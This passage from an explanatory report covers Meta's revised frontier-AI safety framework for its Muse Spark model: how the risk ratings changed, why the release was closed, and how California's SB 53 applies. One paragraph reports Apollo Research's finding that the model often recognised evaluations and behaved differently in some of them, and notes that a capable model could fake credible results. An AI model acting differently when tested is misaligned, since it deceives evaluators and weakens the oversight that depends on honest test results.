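On the bottleneck tests, Muse Spark did no better than Model A on the biological tasks and only slightly better on the chemical ones. Meta could probably have used the reasoning that Song and colleagues applied to Code World Model to rate Muse Spark moderate too, although the model led Kimi K2.5 by eight or nine points on two of the three SecureBio tests. Meta wrote instead that it focused mostly on Muse Spark's absolute performance. So the new wording probably changed the rating, and the higher rating meant that Meta had to show that its safeguards worked.

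It is less clear that the rating affected how Meta released the model. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the closed release as a pivot away from Meta's open-weights strategy. Meta does not claim that it withheld the weights because of biological risk, and if that was the reason, it no longer applied by October.

Meta called the new version "significantly updated and more rigorous", while the AI Safety Index's experts and Axios saw a retreat. Both descriptions are fair, because Meta made the high rating easier to reach but made its consequences milder. The changes therefore gave more to critics who wanted dangerous models identified than to those who wanted them withheld.

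Meta also published a finding from Apollo Research, an outside group that tests AI models for deception. Muse Spark recognised tests as tests more often than any model Apollo had examined before. A model that detects a test might not show its full abilities. Meta followed up and found that this awareness affected behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous abilities. In the tests of dangerous abilities, the model almost never mentioned that it might be under evaluation. Meta accepts, however, that a sophisticated enough model could make its results look credible, and that tests of behaviour alone cannot rule this out.

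Meta also has no outside standard to follow for open releases. *Beyond the Binary* found no commonly adopted rules for when or how to release advanced models openly.

### What California's law adds

Some of the new commitments are no longer entirely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies its strictest duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, decide whether their safeguards are adequate, use outside evaluators, protect their model weights and govern the process. They must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

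The law also requires the company to produce a report when it releases a new frontier model, summarizing its risk assessments and any part outsiders played in them. A model card can serve as this report. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state and may not retaliate against employees who warn of catastrophic dangers.

Several features of Meta's rewrite resemble these requirements, including the figure of 10²⁶ operations, the annual review, the published reasons for changes and the protection for whistleblowers. Meta may have added them partly to comply. The law also sets a numerical threshold for catastrophic harm of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Meta's definition of "catastrophic" includes no number.

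But the law lets Meta set its own thresholds. It does not require Meta to withhold a high-risk model, use a pre-AI baseline or refuse more than 80% of dangerous requests. Meta could lawfully replace "do not release" with "deploy with mitigations" as long as it published the change and its reasons. The law's fines do make it riskier for Meta to ignore whichever version is in force.
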